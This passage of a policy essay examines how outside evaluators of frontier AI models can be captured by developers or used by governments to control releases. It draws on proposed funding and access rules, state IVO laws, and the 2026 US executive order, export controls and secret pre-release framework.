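This calculation favors waiting because it assumes that an institution begun late would not be captured, when a government hiring in a hurry would probably borrow staff from developers. If early and late institutions are equally likely to be captured, and equally harmful when they are, building now is better as long as *c* is below 84%. The risk of capture is therefore a strong argument against building early only if early institutions are much more vulnerable than late ones. They may be, since developers have longer to influence them.

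*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations aren't independent of AI companies, that they shift the burden of proof away from those companies, and that evaluation should receive no more investment. The burden-of-proof objection is a good one if a company can go ahead whenever evaluators fail to find a danger. But ending outside evaluation would leave the public with only the companies' own claims.

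Governments could look for capture before an emergency. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping unmarked trial cases into evaluators' routine work. For AI, a trial case could be a model deliberately trained to have a fault. That would test evaluators' skill more than their willingness to offend a developer they rely on. Having a second evaluator redo a random sample of reports, as in Gujarat, would test both.

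### Independent verification organisations

Many of the 2026 proposals involve independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set standards. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for IVOs, describes a competitive market in which developers volunteer for checks in return for public trust and legal clarity.

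Competition between verifiers could reduce capture or make it worse. *Regulatory Markets* expects competing private regulators to watch one another and perhaps expose those that cheat, but warns that they might collude. It adds that governments would have to be willing to regulate them and would need their own experts to do it. If developers choose their verifier, competition could also increase the pressure to be lenient, as happened with the auditors in Gujarat. Legal benefits add to that pressure by making a pass more valuable. Competition is much safer when someone other than the developer assigns the work.

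Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a fund, and that a separate administrator choose and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator for a conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but it couldn't pick the replacement. American public companies already pay fees in a similar way to support the body that oversees their auditors. The cost would be manageable. If five developers shared the $84 million that IFP proposes for CAISI, each would pay about $17 million a year. The fund should also cover computing, or evaluators would still depend on free use of the developers' models.

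The fees need to be compulsory. Meta set up an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. Donations avoid developers' money but can create a new dependence. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million from a single donor, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026 alone. Government funding avoids private donors, but CAISI's history shows how quickly political support can change.

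A legal right to examine models, including those that companies use only internally, would solve the access problem in a way that money doesn't. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator settle disputes over access, and that evaluators be allowed to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The second rule is easy to implement and useful, because a company could no longer pass by withholding information. It also puts some of the burden of proof back on the developer.

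Under one proposal, an oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. These rules would stop a developer from hiding a finding from the government, but the public would still have to trust the oversight body, which could itself be captured.

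*Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for auditors to define their own criteria, and for cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and developers in either direction. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Strict versions of these rules could do harm in such a small field. METR lists only about two dozen technical staff, and people who used to work for a developer often know best where to look for problems. Temporarily barring them from assessing their former employer would be better than keeping them out of evaluation altogether. Kalkar and colleagues' rules against holding shares in the tested company, or selling it advice, have a much smaller downside.

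Some requirements for independent evaluation are becoming law. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have yearly audits by financially independent auditors. California has created an official status for independent verification organizations (IVOs) but doesn't require anyone to use them, and Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require checks by licensed IVOs every six months, a period in which models' time horizons roughly triple at the current pace. According to Fathom, another federal draft would have IVOs report imminent threats to the Attorney General. Evaluators could then raise the alarm without going through the developer.

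Most of these measures would come too late for a takeoff that began in 2027. Many of the bodies that Kalkar and colleagues describe, including the fund administrator, don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work. Evaluators negotiating with developers now could still ask for longer terms, the right to say when they lacked evidence, and permission to show a government the unredacted report. Developers want the credibility that outside evaluators bring, so evaluators have some bargaining power, especially if they all insist on the same conditions.

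## Evaluation as an instrument of government control

Most ways of protecting evaluators from developers, such as a legal right to examine models, give a government more power, and governments, like developers, can misuse power. Officials who can test a model before its release may soon want to decide whether the company can release it. They could then use that control to help friends or punish critics. The United States came close enough to this in 2026 to serve as a real example of the risk.

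### Three versions of the objection

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock answer three versions of the objection that evaluation could become an instrument of government control. One is that officials with more capacity to regulate will be more eager to do so, and may act too early or unwisely. Winter and Bullock reply that keeping regulators weak on purpose would be short-sighted, and that Congress and the White House should supervise them instead. They add that evaluations and hiring reforms don't give regulators the power to ban anything.

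An agency can respond faster if it may skip public consultation, but citizens then have less say, which may weaken democratic legitimacy. Winter and Bullock accept this trade-off, but they think an unprepared government is more likely to do something very undemocratic, such as taking over AI development in a panic and running it like the Manhattan Project. A prepared government would have other choices and more time to debate them.

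They take the third version, concentration of power, most seriously. A government could use its new capacity to entrench itself and punish its opponents. They therefore left broader emergency powers out of their proposals and suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. But they think a government is quite unlikely to do harm by being very good at safety evaluations.

The essay came out in April 2026, and the events of June exposed a gap in these replies. The replies mostly concern new powers, but the US government already had the power to take a leading model off the market. White House supervision also offers no protection when the White House itself wants to act. The government can already intervene without good testers, so the practical question is what they add.

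### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom they would choose with officials.

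The 30 days therefore come before release to the partners, which may be well before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have a model to themselves. In principle, a model could stay limited to the partners indefinitely.

The order also moved testing towards the intelligence agencies. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the order divided responsibility among the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and others, instead of giving CAISI the central role. It makes sense to involve the NSA, which knows a great deal about hacking, but outsiders can't check a classified test, and the government is also a customer for the models it assesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial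 Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum, signed three days after the order, that told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that wants a powerful hacking model for its own work may not be the best judge of who else should have it.

### The legal dispute over the June controls

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did this with an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, no government had previously used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model.

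Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. Commerce cited a rule covering military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Even if that law covers AI models, it is unclear whether a user who gets an answer from a model has received an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet never sees its weights or source code, and in 2016 Commerce said that potential access alone is not a release.

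Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers. The essay makes the good point that people can also, with a lot of effort, reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, yet the export rules don't treat sharing the compiled version with a foreigner as a release.

Commerce's position has some support. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Commerce's authority over technologies with both civilian and military uses looks broad at first glance, and that Commerce has signalled for years that this authority covers advanced AI.

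The courts may never settle the matter. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer suggests other companies may also get faster and better results that way. This is probably sound commercial advice, since a company losing sales every day can't wait for a judgment. But if companies negotiate instead of suing, a government can use a doubtful power repeatedly without a court ever ruling on it.

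### Is this licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before releasing a product. The administration says it has not created such a system. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a way to advance innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. According to Fox Business, the administration blamed the June controls on Anthropic's "recklessness".

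The release of GPT-5.6 fits this description less well. OpenAI showed the government the model's capabilities before the launch. On 26 June it released only a limited preview, to partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could launch the model broadly. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes that the president now in effect sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public can have them.

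OpenAI could presumably have refused, since the order gave officials no power to stop the launch. But two weeks earlier it had seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. If a company is ready to launch but waits until officials agree, the government is in practice licensing the launch, even if the order calls it something else.

In some ways, the arrangement is worse than an ordinary licence, which usually comes with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argues that people should know the rules in advance and that governments should treat similar cases alike. The June controls fell short of both standards. Nobody had expected them, and they applied only to Anthropic, although CyberScoop's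 *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* reported that older models, including open and Chinese ones, already had the abilities that had alarmed officials.

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military uses of Claude. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that some suspect the dispute influenced the controls, and that the administration's allies deny it. There isn't enough public evidence to say who is right.

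### A secret framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around the start of August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

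The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has a record of retaliating against AI companies and hasn't earned the public's trust. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

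On 30 October the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list. One record is the seven-page framework itself. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the document covering the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners that could use a model before its release.

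Those messages run from 25 June, the day before GPT-5.6's limited launch, to 17 September. Officials were therefore approving early users five weeks before the framework existed. The approvals continued for about twelve weeks in all, so GPT-5.6 was probably not an isolated case.

The government says that disclosure could gravely damage national security and reveal companies' confidential customer lists. Some secrecy is reasonable, especially about the test tasks, but it is much harder to see why the deadlines, the division of responsibilities or the process for challenging a decision need to be secret. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. The second question matters a great deal to AISI, which depends on access to unreleased American models.

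### What testing contributed

Opponents of government testing could say that the testing made these interventions possible. Their best example is GPT-5.6, since officials could ask OpenAI to hold back the launch only because they knew about it in advance. A test also led to the controls on Fable 5, though Amazon's researchers ran it. More testers would find more flaws, and each flaw could give an official a reason to step in.

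Supporters can answer that officials acted in June without good testing, and that better testing would have produced a narrower response. The Brennan Center notes that Commerce imposed the controls before the order's classified tests could have existed, and that the order gave Commerce only a consulting role in developing them. By Anthropic's account, CAISI considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Winter and Bullock predict that a better-informed government will not need to be so heavy-handed in an emergency. If officials had known that weaker models could find the same software flaws, they might have asked Anthropic to block Amazon's technique and left the model available in the meantime.

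The supporters' account fits Fable 5 better, while the opponents' account fits GPT-5.6 better, although officials' influence there came more from early access than from skill at testing. Neither case shows that better testers would have changed officials' minds. Good information makes a narrow response possible, but an official who wants to punish a company can ignore the information.

The most useful evidence would be government records, which would show when Commerce received results from CAISI or the NSA and whether those results changed the letter. If Commerce drafted a worldwide ban before it had any results, testing didn't cause the ban. The opponents would have a much stronger case if a government test came first and officials then went far beyond its results.

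Future decisions will also help show whether testing restrains officials, so that they usually back down after a reassuring result, or gives them an excuse to impose broad bans over minor findings. A comparison with Britain offers only weak evidence. Britain's AISI is a stronger institute than the American CAISI, and the British government hasn't forced a leading model off the market, but it also has much less power over American developers.

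Counting interventions alone would be misleading. Suppose that without good testers a government blocks two models in three years, both by mistake, and that with good testers it blocks five over the same period, only one by mistake. Testing would have more than doubled the number of interventions while halving the number of mistaken ones. Libertarians and safety advocates could agree on those numbers and still disagree about whether testing had succeeded.

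### Who holds the option

A financial option never has negative value to its owner, who can let it expire. The case for keeping governments' options open borrows this idea, but officials decide when to use the option and the public bears the consequences. If officials use it badly, the public may be worse off than without it.

Suppose the power to block a model is worth 10 to the public when officials use it well and does harm of 40 when they abuse it. If the chance of abuse is above 20%, the public would be better off with nobody having the power. At 25%, its expected value is −2.5. Now suppose court review cuts the chance of abuse to 5% but also slows officials down, so that good use is worth only 8. The expected value is then 5.6. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how rules can matter more than the quality of the tests. Better testers would raise the value of good use, but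 they can do little about an official who doesn't care what the tests found.

Publishing the criteria is the easiest safeguard. The government could say what kinds of ability concern it, who decides and how long the decision may take, while keeping the test tasks secret. Companies could then compare their treatment, which would make favouritism easier to spot. Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger, whether published or classified, should serve only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous abilities and checks for later changes to the model.

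Congress could give the government the power to block models while setting limits on that power. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction to be temporary, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build free-speech protections into any licensing system, although it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. In American law, such protections usually include clear standards and a prompt decision by a judge.

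A mandatory system with these limits might be less open to abuse than a voluntary one with secret rules. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the June order well structured but thinks it should have been mandatory. Just Security's article on the "chokepoint state" warns that making the existing process mandatory would entrench the leading companies, which helped design it. To avoid this, Congress would have to change the process as well as make it mandatory.

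Court review is harder to fit into a fast takeoff. If waiting for a ruling reduced the value of good use from 8 to 2 in the example above, the power would have a slightly negative value, even with only a 5% chance of abuse. A better rule for emergencies would let officials act immediately but make their order expire after 14 days unless a judge or Congress approved it. Under that rule, the June controls would have needed approval by 26 June, four days before the government lifted them. This would still leave time to correct a mistake in a takeoff lasting several weeks, but a takeoff lasting days would be over before the review. The only effective limits would then be those already in law on who may give an order and what it may cover.

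Assigning model testing and the power to restrict models to separate bodies would protect the testers as well as the public. CAISI and the export-control bureau both belong to the Commerce Department, so the same Secretary oversees the people who assess a model and the people who can ban it. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and developers who expect early testing to delay a launch may grant access later or not at all. The Brennan Center points out that Congress could create and fund an independent testing authority.

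A drawback of independence is that officials find it easier to ignore a body they don't control. Congress could require whoever blocks a model to send Congress the testers' findings the same day, in classified form if necessary, with a written explanation of any disagreement with them. Under that rule, members of Congress would have known on 12 June whether the government's testers agreed with the ban.
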